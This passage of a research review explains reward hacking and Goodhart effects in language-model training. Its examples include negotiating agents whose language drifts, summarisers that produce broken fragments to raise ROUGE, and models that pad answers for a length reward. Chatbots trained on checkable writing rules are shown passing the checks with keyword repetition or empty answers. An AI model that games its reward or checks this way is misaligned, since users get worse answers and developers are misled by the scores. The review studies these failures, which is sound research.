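| β | Average proxy reward | Share of third output | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.552 | 2% | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.594 | 4% | 0.824 |
| 0.04 | 0.617 | 6% | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 0.625 | 23% | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.634 | 69% | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 0.640 | 99.9% | 0.401 |

Acceptability improves at first because the policy shifts probability from the second output to the first. Once the policy rarely produces the second output, it can gain more reward only by shifting probability from the first output to the third. That adds about 0.02 to the average reward and reduces acceptability by more than half. A developer watching only the reward would see slow, steady progress throughout.

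*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes defining reward hacking as what happens when a proxy correlates with true quality under the original policy, but optimising it produces a policy with lower true quality than the original. By that definition, hacking begins here when β is below about 0.008. At β = 0.01 the policy is already over-optimised but still better than the untrained model.

The problem in this example is only that the correlation came from outputs the model commonly wrote. The third output doesn't sacrifice acceptability to gain reward, so no shared budget is involved. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to the difference between interpolation, which estimates within the range of the data, and extrapolation, which goes beyond it. Typical outputs are safe, but strong optimisation leaves the typical range, and the change can be so sharp that it is hard to anticipate.

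### Selecting a score's errors

In the simplest model of an imperfect measure, which Manheim and Garrabrant use, the proxy equals true quality plus random noise. Suppose quality and noise both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A response that scores 4 then has an expected quality of 2, and the other 2 points are expected noise. If a developer picks the best-scoring of 1,000 responses, its score will average about 4.6 and its quality about 2.3.

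Any inexact measure has this effect. In this model, quality still rises with the score, but only half as fast, so this kind of noise makes optimisation improve quality less than the score suggests without making it harmful.

The result changes if very large errors are more common than in a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. Long-tailed errors make the strong form more likely. As a rough illustration, suppose a scorer measures quality perfectly except for a bug that adds 50 points to one response in a thousand, whatever its quality. The best-scoring of 100 responses has an average quality of about 2.3, but the best-scoring of 1,000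 averages only about 1.4, because the larger sample usually contains a response with the bug.

With well-behaved errors, there is also a limit to how much quality optimisation can add. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat training on human preferences as a choice among responses whose true qualities follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain in quality is at most

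$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

K is the allowed KL divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons people have made, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With K = 8, the gain is at most four standard deviations, and reaching that ceiling requires pM to be at least about 1,500. A ceiling of five standard deviations requires K = 12.5 and pM of at least about 134,000. If the developer raises K without collecting more comparisons, the ceiling stays the same, and Aouad and colleagues warn that the extra divergence risks over-optimisation.

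A program that counts letters makes no random mistakes. Its only error is the difference between the count and what the developer wanted, which is largest for strings like "eeee…". Random noise is therefore a poor explanation for why text collapses under a rule that a program can check. Noise probably matters more for reward models, which are statistical estimates from limited data.

### The four types of Goodhart effect

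Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures into four types. In *regressional* Goodhart, selection picks up noise along with quality. In *extremal* Goodhart, a correlation fails outside the range where people observed it, as with Gans's third output. They divide the extremal type into two cases. In the first, the measure is a simplification that is accurate only in the ordinary range, like a straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve. In the second, the relationship itself changes at some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for.

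*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. For example, if a teacher raises the grades in the register, the pupils don't know any more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies this to the length of answers. Informative answers may be longer and better, so a reward model can learn to give longer answers higher scores. Training then makes answers longer without making them more informative.

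*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent who has its own goals and knowingly exploits the measure. Text can collapse under a letter bonus without such an agent. The standard example of adversarial Goodhart is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this type aside because the language models it tested in 2022 were too weak for such strategies, and it warned that its results might not hold for stronger models.

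This scheme has no separate type for competition for limited room. The extremal type is closest, because in the website example the proxy and true quality rise together up to a point and then diverge, but the cause is different. A more accurate picture of unusual text would help with Gans's third output, whereas the website's designers could understand their trade-off perfectly and still lose quality if they left two attributes out of the reward.

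### When a proxy cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied whether a proxy can be simpler than true quality but never conflict with it. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such policies exist, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising it can never lower true quality.

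One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. This proxy is hackable. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner.

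That second proxy is safe only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose one policy is to clean just the attic, which gives a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 1. Another is to always clean the kitchen and clean the attic nine times in ten, which gives an average proxy score of 0.9 and an average true value of 1.9. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, even though its true value is lower.

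Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy is hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers true quality. If the set of available policies includes every small variation on some policy, an unhackable proxy must either score all the policies equally or rank them exactly as true quality does. The proof for the broadest set of policies uses mixtures, which choose at random between a policy that is best by both measures and one that is worst by both. Every other policy matches some mixture on the proxy and some mixture on true quality. Suppose a policy matches a mixture with 70% of the best policy on the proxy, but only 40% on true quality. It then has a higher proxy reward and lower quality than a 55% mixture, so the proxy is hackable. To rule this out, the two percentages must agree for every policy, which means the two measures give the same ranking.

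Restricting attention to policies that already score well on the proxy, or to nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, but restricting it to a finite list does. For example, if a developer chooses among three fixed policies with true qualities of 1, 2 and 3, a proxy that scores them 1, 1 and 2 fails to distinguish the first two but never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Skalse and colleagues showed that useful unhackable proxies exist for finite lists in general. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later corrected the theorem by adding a technical condition that excludes some degenerate lists.

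A language model assigns probabilities to responses, so it is more like the robot that can act at random. The theorem may not strictly apply to it, because even a large network can represent only a small fraction of all possible distributions over text. The definition is also very strict, since it counts a conflict between any two policies, including ones that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues themselves say that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked.

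### Where true quality turns down

The path that training takes therefore matters, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes it geometrically. The paper represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and each reward corresponds to a direction in that space. The angle between two directions measures how much the two rewards differ.

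A simplified version has two dimensions, a policy's average score for a rewarded letter and its average score for coherence. Neither score can be negative, and together they can add up to at most 10. The proxy is the letter score alone. Training starts at a letter score of 3 and a coherence score of 4, and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| Letter score | Coherence | True quality if coherence counts double | True quality if the letter counts double |
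|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 11 | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

At first the policy raises its letter score without losing coherence, so true quality rises under either definition. Once the letter score reaches 6, the policy can raise the proxy further only by giving up a point of coherence for each point it gains on letters. From then on, true quality keeps rising if the letter score counts double, but if coherence counts double, it falls and ends below where it started.

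The two cases differ in the angle between the proxy and true quality, which is about 63 degrees in the first and 27 degrees in the second. In general, if the angle is below 90 degrees, true quality rises until the path reaches the first edge. The path bends at each new edge and may turn away from true quality. Karwowski and colleagues show that the bends tend to get sharper as optimisation continues, which makes a fall in true quality more likely.

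This also explains how a proxy can be hackable without doing harm for a while. Even at the starting point, a policy could gain one letter point and lose one coherence point, which would lower quality from 11 to 10 when coherence counts double. Training doesn't produce that change because the policy can gain letter points directly, which raises the proxy faster.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the account in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. True quality rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They made their proxies by blending the true reward with a random one, so that percentage doesn't apply to language models. The result does suggest that a downturn is common but not inevitable.

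They also derived a rule for stopping in time. A developer who knows that the angle is at most θ should stop when the proxy gained per unit of distance drops below the sine of θ times the length of the proxy's direction. In the example that length is 1, and the gain per unit of distance is 1 before the edge and about 0.71 along it. If θ is 63 degrees, its sine is 0.89, so the developer should stop at the edge. If θ is 27 degrees, its sine is 0.45, so the developer should continue. In their experiments the rule always prevented the downturn, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It gives up reward because it assumes the largest angle the developer allows for. A developer who allowed for 63 degrees when the real angle was 27 would stop at a quality of 16 when 20 was available.

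### When to expect no loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that more of a rewarded attribute always brings more reward, so it doesn't cover a capped reward. If the website's designers capped the proxy at 10, the optimiser could stop with all four attributes at 5, which gives the highest true quality. With a cap of 14, an optimiser that earned full reward could reach a true quality of at most 16. But under the cap of 10, the optimiser could also earn full reward with the two rewarded attributes at 5 and the other two at zero, for a true quality of only 10. The cap therefore still needs something like a small KL penalty beside it, as the capped letter count did.

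Slack in the budget also prevents a loss, at least for a time. Suppose the website's attributes start at 3, 3, 4 and 4, which uses only half the budget. Revenue and engagement can then rise to about 5.8 each while the other two stay at 4, and true quality goes from 14 to 19.7. Similarly, a model that pads its summaries can get down to fifty words by cutting the padding. Slack prevents a loss only if the optimiser doesn't waste anything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that, in the worst case, an optimiser might destroy a great deal of an unrewarded attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. They show that, with an efficient optimiser, small steps improve true quality if the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivity. The designers would then have to change the proxy as the sensitivities changed.

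A proxy can misjudge many outputs and still do no harm in the end if its best output is also the best by true quality. Gans proves that when the KL penalty is weak enough, a policy trained on one objective falls short of the best possible result on another unless the two objectives share their best outputs. In the three-output example, lowering the third output's spurious score from 1.0 to 0.9 would cut its reward from 0.64 to 0.60. The first output would then have the highest reward, and average acceptability would approach 0.9 as the penalty weakened. The proxy would still be hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, because it would still rank the third output above the second.

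This guarantee depends on the proxy having a single best output. Under a checkable writing rule such as the fifty-word limit, many responses tie for the top score, so the reward alone doesn't determine which one the policy writes.

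## Early cases: text generators trained on a single score

Between 2017 and 2024, researchers trained text generators to negotiate good deals, match reference summaries, help a partner translate, sound positive or write long answers. The proxy reward went up each time, but the damage to the writing varied. Some models lost their grammar, some repeated themselves or added irrelevant sentences, and one wrote fluent stories that all ended at a wedding.

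### Negotiating agents that drifted from English

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) built agents that bargained in English over a few books, hats and balls. Each agent had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and its reward was the value of the items it won. If the two agents reported different deals, both scored zero. The researchers also wanted the agents to negotiate with people, but the points didn't measure the quality of the agents' English.

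The model first learned from 5,808 conversations between people. It wrote fluent English but compromised too easily, so Lewis and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train it against a copy of itself. When they updated both copies, the messages diverged from human language, probably because two agents that change together can end up using any code that gets them a deal. They give no examples or measurements, so it is hard to know how severe the divergence was.

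To stop this, the researchers froze the partner, which had learned to imitate people, and added one update on human conversations after every four reinforcement learning updates. The agent's perplexity on human messages then rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, and even that rise could reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse English.

The agent's average score against the original model, its frozen training partner, rose from 5.4 to 7.1. Against people, it fell from 4.7 to 4.3 because the share of negotiations that ended in a deal dropped from 76.5% to 67.3%. The trained agent tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. This worked on the frozen partner, but people walked away. The frozen partner helped preserve the agent's English, but it was a poor proxy for a human negotiator.

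The strongest version of the agent, which also simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing each message, often wrote "I agree" and then made a counter-offer. Each half was good English, but the combination was incoherent and people found it frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that such openings usually came just before the end of a negotiation in the human conversations, and that the agent therefore used them to try to get its offer accepted.

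### A summariser trained on word overlap

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model to summarise news articles, with ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE is a family of scores that compare a summary with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with other words in between.

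The researchers compared a model trained only to predict the human summaries, the same model after further training on ROUGE-L alone, and a model trained on both objectives together. For each of 100 articles, five people rated each model's summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
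| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on ROUGE-L alone had the highest overlap and the worst readability. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button starts with two good sentences and later breaks down into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." This summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the summary from the model trained only on human summaries. In the reference summary, Hamilton out-qualified and finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at every race. The fragments contain many of the same words, and ROUGE counts the overlap even when the words don't form a sentence. The fragments also state that Button, who never started the race, finished ahead of Rosberg.

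The mixed objective combined the two losses, which are the quantities that training tries to reduce:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{supervised}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984$$

The supervised loss rises when the model gives a low probability to the human summaries, so minimizing it pulls the model back towards ordinary sentences. This loss has a weight of only 0.0016 because γ corrects for the difference in scale between the two losses.

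This restored readability but reduced overlap somewhat. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles in the table, the mixed model kept 1.57 of the 2.86 points that ROUGE training had added to ROUGE-1. On New York Times articles it kept 2.77 of 2.96 points, though Paulus and colleagues didn't collect human ratings there. The mixed model scored 0.28 points higher on readability than the purely supervised model, which could be due to chance, but the recovery from 4.18 to 7.04 is much too large to be explained by chance.

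The human summaries restored fluency but did not make the model's output accurate. In the same example, the mixed model wrote "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is grammatical but false. The supervised model had also made things up, so this weakness was already there.

Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The summaries then almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

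### Language drift between cooperating agents

Researchers call the negotiators' problem *language drift*. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured it by linking two translation models, one that translated French captions into English and one that translated that English into German. The French–English model's reward was the log-probability that the English–German model gave to the correct German caption. Nothing rewarded good English, but the researchers had English versions of the captions, so they could score the model's English with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

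Training both models together raised the German score from 16.3 to 24.5 and cut the English score from 27.2 to 12.4. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the English message was "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". The German translation still mentioned an old man, so "teaching" had apparently come to mean "man". The model also used "punk" in 15 of 35 captions about a child, although no training text connected the two words. Lee and colleagues limited message length because training did not reward the model for stopping, and the repetition would have been worse without that limit.

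Most of the improvement in German didn't require changing the English. When the researchers froze the French–English model and trained only the English–German one, the German score reached 22.4 and the English stayed the same. Allowing the English to change raised the German score by only 2.1 more points and lowered the English score by nearly 15.

They then added to the reward the log-probability of the English message under a separate language model and a program's score for how well the message matched the photograph that the caption described. The table shows the results with the language model trained on image captions.

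| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the English–German model | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both models, German reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| With the photograph term | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| With the language-model term | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| With both terms | 26.2 | 27.9 |

The photograph term alone did little for grammar. The language-model term restored most of the grammar but also encouraged stray quotation marks, which are common in many texts used to train language models and rare in captions. Using both terms gave the best English and the best German, so better German did not require broken English in this game. Training on the German reward alone had failed to find this better solution.

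### Imitation as a remedy

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) used the same translation game in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*. Joint training raised the German score by 11.3 BLEU but lowered the English score by 10.2, and the model invented words such as "acacgame" by joining pieces of rare words.

Their remedy is to copy the model, train the copy briefly on the task, and then train the original for a limited number of steps to imitate the copy's messages. They then repeat this with the updated model. The short period of imitation is meant to pass on regular patterns more easily than odd habits. A separate language model usually assigned a higher probability to the original model's English after imitation than to the copy's. The method raised the German score by 12.6 BLEU and kept the English score at its original level.

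The drift returned when Lu and colleagues ended the imitation phases after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary training. In every case the English score soon dropped sharply while the German score kept rising, because the training still did not reward good English.

They also tried mixing in supervised training on human text, which had worked for summaries. When this training had a weight of 0.1, German improved by 11.8 BLEU but the English still drifted. With a weight of 5, the English was preserved but German ended 3.6 BLEU below the result of the imitation method.

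In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), the same group found that mixed training could also fail late. The English score held up for about 150,000 steps and then collapsed. Giving the human text more weight only delayed the collapse and reduced the German score. Early in training, the updates for the two objectives were roughly at right angles, so improving one didn't harm the other, but around the time of the collapse they began to point in opposite directions. This resembles the website example, where revenue could grow with little harm to other goals, but only up to a point. The researchers don't know exactly how the conflict leads to drift. They suspect the conflict arises because the human text came from talks and the game used captions.

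The imitation method also had a weakness, because the model gave human translations a lower probability. Mixing human text into the copy's training while leaving the imitation phase unchanged avoided the late collapse and produced the highest English score.

### Fluent messages with private meanings

BLEU doesn't measure whether people would understand the messages. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested this with human listeners. A speaker model saw two cartoon scenes and described one, and a listener had to pick the described scene. The reward depended on whether a listener model, learning alongside the speaker, picked correctly.

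Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. In *structural* drift, the messages stop being grammatical. In *semantic* drift, words no longer fit what they describe, as when "punk" means "child". In *pragmatic* drift, the speaker and its partner give a message a meaning that a person wouldn't. The table shows how often listeners chose the right one of two similar scenes, where guessing would be right half the time.

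| How the speaker learned | Partner model correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| From the reward alone, without any English | 98% | 50% |
| From human captions alone | 77% | 78% |
| From captions, then the reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| From captions and the reward together | 94% | 71% |
| By choosing among a frozen model's captions | 83% | 86% |

Without a KL penalty, the captioning model's output degenerated into repetition such as "camping camping." The penalty brought back readable sentences, but people still did worse with them than with captions from a model never trained on the reward.

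The speaker in the last row did better because the reward never changed the captioning model. That model produced 20 captions, and a separate component learned to choose the most useful one, so the grammar could be no worse than the captioner's own. But the method only works if at least one of the 20 captions suits the task, and Lazaridou and colleagues expected poor results with a more general model such as GPT-2.

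Pragmatic drift can occur even when every message is good English. In another experiment, the speaker could only choose from captions that people had written for the scene. When training on the reward also changed how both models processed images, the partner model picked the right scene 96% of the time and people did so 88% of the time. One message, "Mike has a hat", was true of both scenes, so a test of grammar or factual accuracy would have found nothing wrong with it. People had to guess which scene it meant, but the partner chose correctly, so the message must have carried some extra meaning for the two models.

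### Stories that ended in wedding parties

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a blog post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, describes an OpenAI model whose reward came from a second model that predicted how positive a text was. The researchers accidentally over-optimised it, and its stories then ended in a wedding party whatever the prompt. The transitions to the party usually made sense, but in at least one case the model ended the current story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding party.

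The sentiment model probably rated weddings as positive with much more confidence than other happy events. A wedding would then be the highest-scoring ending for any story. If the reward had also measured how well a story suited its prompt, the highest-scoring endings would have differed between prompts. That reward still would not have favored variety among answers to the same prompt. Korbak and colleagues describe the loss of that variety as distribution collapse.

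Someone who graded these fluent stories one at a time could miss the problem, as Holtzman and colleagues warned. The account is anecdotal and doesn't include how many stories the researchers read, how long they trained the model, or a fix for the problem.

Models can also lose variety without reinforcement learning. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 often chose 97 when asked for a random number up to 100, and Janus at first blamed training on human feedback, but later learned that the model probably hadn't been trained with reinforcement learning. A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, explains that it had been trained on highly rated samples instead, and reports that some models trained with reinforcement learning gave more varied output than their base models. Keeping only highly rated samples still selects for a score, so the correction mostly changes which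 method is to blame, rather than the general explanation that selecting for a score reduces variety.

### A reward for length alone

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, gave a chatbot a reward equal to the number of words in its answer divided by 100. They used a strong reward model, StarlingRM-34B, as a stand-in for true quality. The StarlingRM-34B score rose for the first 1,000 training steps and then, despite a KL penalty, fell for the rest of the run while the length reward kept rising.

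*A Long Way To Go* found that a length reward reproduced most of the gains from preference training. Kim and Seo point out that those runs lasted at most 400 steps, so they would have ended before the decline began.

Kim and Seo then added features to the reward one at a time. They first multiplied length by the share of the answer's three-word sequences that were distinct. A text has about as many three-word sequences as words, so this product is roughly the number of distinct sequences divided by 100. Pasting in a second copy of a paragraph therefore adds almost nothing to the reward, but an irrelevant new paragraph adds as much as a relevant one. Next, they multiplied by a score for how closely the answer's meaning matched the question.

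The last version used different rewards for two kinds of question. For open questions, such as how to make a good first impression, it still rewarded long, varied and relevant answers. For questions with a constrained answer, such as how many films a series has, it ignored length and rewarded similarity to a reference answer. GPT-4 sorted the questions, and the researchers agreed with it on about 83% of a sample of 100.

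The table's first three columns of results describe one chatbot's answers. The last column gives a second chatbot's ROUGE-L score on a range of other language tasks.

| Reward | Tokens per answer | Repetition of four-word sequences | Relevant sentences | Score on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 126 | 0.05 | 85.9% | 34.9 |
| Length | 351 | 0.32 | 76.5% | 7.4 |
| Length and variety | 285 | 0.17 | 81.6% | 13.1 |
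| Length, variety and relevance | 305 | 0.13 | 84.8% | 22.6 |
| Different rewards by question type | 243 | 0.09 | 85.1% | 34.9 |

The length reward led to repetitive and irrelevant text. The model's response to a question about why people eat turkey at Thanksgiving contained a statement that it didn't know, the same question, an answer and then a repeat of a whole paragraph. The variety term roughly halved the repetition, and the relevance term brought the share of relevant sentences almost back to its starting level.

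These features still did not measure whether the model followed instructions. When asked for three antonyms of "laureating", the model trained on length, variety and relevance gave a much longer list that included "honoring" and "praising", which are closer to synonyms. The model whose reward depended on the type of question gave three suitable words. Length probably also explains some of the lower scores on other tasks, because extra words reduce the overlap with a short reference answer.

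Only the last reward raised the StarlingRM score throughout training for both chatbots. With two stronger starting models, the gains from this reward levelled off after about 5,000 steps for the smaller model and 2,000 for the larger. StarlingRM is an imperfect measure of quality. When Kim and Seo trained the second chatbot directly on StarlingRM's score, GPT-4 chose its answers more often than those from any other version, but the chatbot's score on other tasks fell from 34.9 to 17.3.

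## Training on checkable writing rules: better compliance, worse answers

Kim and Seo rewarded their chatbot for long answers, which nobody had asked for and users may not have wanted. Developers more often reward a model for following a rule in the prompt, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Following that rule is part of what the user asked for, so a higher reward does improve the answer in that respect, but the rest of the answer can still get worse.

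### How IFEval and IFBench check a rule

The standard test of this skill is IFEval, from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), and developers routinely report their models' scores on it. Each of its 541 prompts includes at least one rule that a short program can check. The rules fall into 25 types, including some that fix the number of words or paragraphs, ban commas, or require lower-case letters throughout. Another type requires a given letter to appear a given number of times, whereas the worked example gave a point for every extra "e".

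Zhou and colleagues wrote each prompt by adding one to three random rules to an ordinary request. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, then edited the results by hand. The strict score runs the checking program on the unedited response. The loose score also accepts a response that passes after the program removes asterisks, the first line or the last line, so an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" doesn't make the response fail.

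Neither score measures the quality of the answer. For example, one prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. A response that gives a name, a place and a year would pass even if all three were wrong.

By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of rule. They built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of rule, such as ending every sentence with an emoji, using no word more than a few times, and starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. Most of the requests come from real conversations with chatbots. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1, scored below 50%. The researchers also wrote 29 types of rule for training, two of which involve counting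 letters.

These scores influence how people compare models. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis measures instruction following only by how often a model passes IFBench's checks.

### Turning the checks into a reward

The program that scores a test response can also score a training response. For a prompt with n rules, Yoon and colleagues use the share of rules that the response follows:

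$$r(c, y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(c_i, y)$$

Here y is the response, c is the list of rules, and v is 1 if the response passes a check and 0 if it fails. A response that follows two rules out of three scores 0.67. Pyatkin and colleagues use a weighted sum of the checks instead of an average. Both groups train with GRPO, as Mukherjee did in the length experiment.

The request itself, x, doesn't appear in the formula. Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what is missing. The probability of a response given both the request and the rules is proportional to two factors:

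$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\; p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor is the probability that the response follows the rules, and the checks measure that. The second is the probability of the response given the request alone, which the reward leaves out.

A reward that checks only whether an answer follows the rules can favour bad answers indirectly, even though a good answer that follows them earns as much as a bad one. Suppose each sentence a model writes independently has a 95% chance of following a rule. An answer of 20 sentences then passes about 36% of the time, and an answer of two sentences about 90% of the time. Training would favour the short answer even though no rule mentions length. If a rule sets a minimum length, the easiest way to follow all the rules may be to repeat the same few words.

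### Higher compliance, lower ratings

Pyatkin and colleagues further trained a version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, that had already been trained with DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Of the tests in the table, AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare a model's answers to ordinary requests with those of a fixed reference model. The last three tests cover school mathematics, general knowledge and a mix of reasoning problems.

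| Test | Before rule training | After rule training |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 68.7 | 68.9 |

The model became much better at following rules, including types of rule it had never trained on. Its score on IFBench's word-level rules rose from 7.0 to 48.1. Its scores in mathematics, knowledge and reasoning barely changed, but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell by more than a third. The model had scored 12.4 on that benchmark before preference training, so training on rules undid more than half of the gain from preference training.

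This pattern suggests that the model kept its knowledge but wrote answers that the judge rated lower. The three tests with steady scores only measure whether the final answer is right, so they would probably miss a decline in the writing around it.

Pyatkin and colleagues show one extreme output, written in response to a prompt about a flower shop. The shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and would sell 25 more for every yuan it takes off the price. The task is to find the discount that gives the highest profit. The prompt also sets four rules for the answer: use the word "interview" at least five times, write at least 972 words, include the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and highlight at least six passages.

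The model's response repeats those five words in bold and never starts on the problem. The solution takes a few lines. With a discount of x yuan, the profit is (40 − x)(20 + 25x), which peaks at 10,404 yuan when x is 19.6. A writer could explain this in 972 words and include "interview" and "shoulder", so the rules make the answer clumsy but don't prevent it. The repeated keywords are the closest published equivalent to the "eeee…" of the worked example, and they come from a model that had been a competent assistant.

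To look beyond a single output, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to rate how well responses answered the request with the rule removed. It rated the model's answers lower after the training on both IFEval and IFBench prompts. The researchers call this over-optimisation and tried to remedy it by adding a reward model's score.

### Measuring the lost quality

Yoon and colleagues measured the loss in response quality directly in October 2026. Four of their five training settings used Qwen3 models, with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and with or without a thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. The fifth used the same Tülu model as Pyatkin and colleagues. The training data had 95,373 prompts, each with one to five rules. Constraint satisfaction is the percentage of IFBench prompts whose rules the model followed, and response quality is a rating from 1 to 10 by GPT-5.6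 Sol.

| Measure | Before rule training | After rule training |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction, average of five settings | 26.98 | 44.93 |
| Response quality, average of five settings | 4.51 | 2.96 |
| Constraint satisfaction, Qwen3-1.7B without thinking | 22.22 | 41.44 |
| Response quality, Qwen3-1.7B without thinking | 3.98 | 2.16 |
| Tokens per response, Qwen3-1.7B without thinking | 485 | 152 |

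Quality fell in all five settings, even with a KL penalty (β = 0.001). Penalties strong enough to preserve quality removed most of the gain in compliance.

The small Qwen model's answers shrank to less than a third of their former length and became much less likely as answers to the request. Under the reference model, given the request without the rule, their average log-probability per token fell from −1.50 to −5.91, so perplexity rose from about 4.5 to about 370. Some of that rise is harmless, because text that follows an odd rule is less likely when the prompt omits the rule. But the printed examples show that the answers also lost much of their content.

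One user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, as a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. Before training, the model defined all four but didn't use the marks. After training, it used the marks correctly but listed the four words without definitions. The rating fell from 5 to 1. A model trained on the same prompts with a different reward gave four definitions, each with the right mark, so it was easy to follow the rule and still answer the question.

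The starting models did worst on word-level rules, such as the one about successive letters of the alphabet. Training raised compliance most on these rules, but it also lowered quality most and made the answers much shorter. This fits the idea that writing less is an easy way to avoid breaking a difficult rule.

Released models show a similar pattern. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo 3 models at several stages of training, so Yoon and colleagues compared three models after DPO with the same models after reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. In all three pairs, the later model followed more rules and gave worse answers. This evidence is less direct than that from the five controlled runs, because the reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, which may have contributed to the changes.

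The tests also covered frontier models, the most capable available, and averaged ratings from three strong model judges. All the models answered well when the prompt contained only the request. Adding a rule lowered the quality of their answers, and the models that followed the most rules tended to decline the most. For one request, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model, gave an answer that scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00.

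This comparison shows that even very capable models can score high on IFBench while giving poor answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro was clearly able to write a good explanation, and a good explanation can contain exactly five numbers. The comparison can't show that rewards for following rules caused the decline, because the models differ in many other ways. A model that follows every rule strictly might sacrifice more of its answer's quality to do so, for reasons other than those rewards.

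### The cost of the rule and the loss from training

A rule can make an answer worse even if nobody has trained the model on rules. Let Q₀ be the quality of a model's answers before training on rules and Q₁ the quality afterwards. For a request x with a rule c, the total loss splits into two parts:

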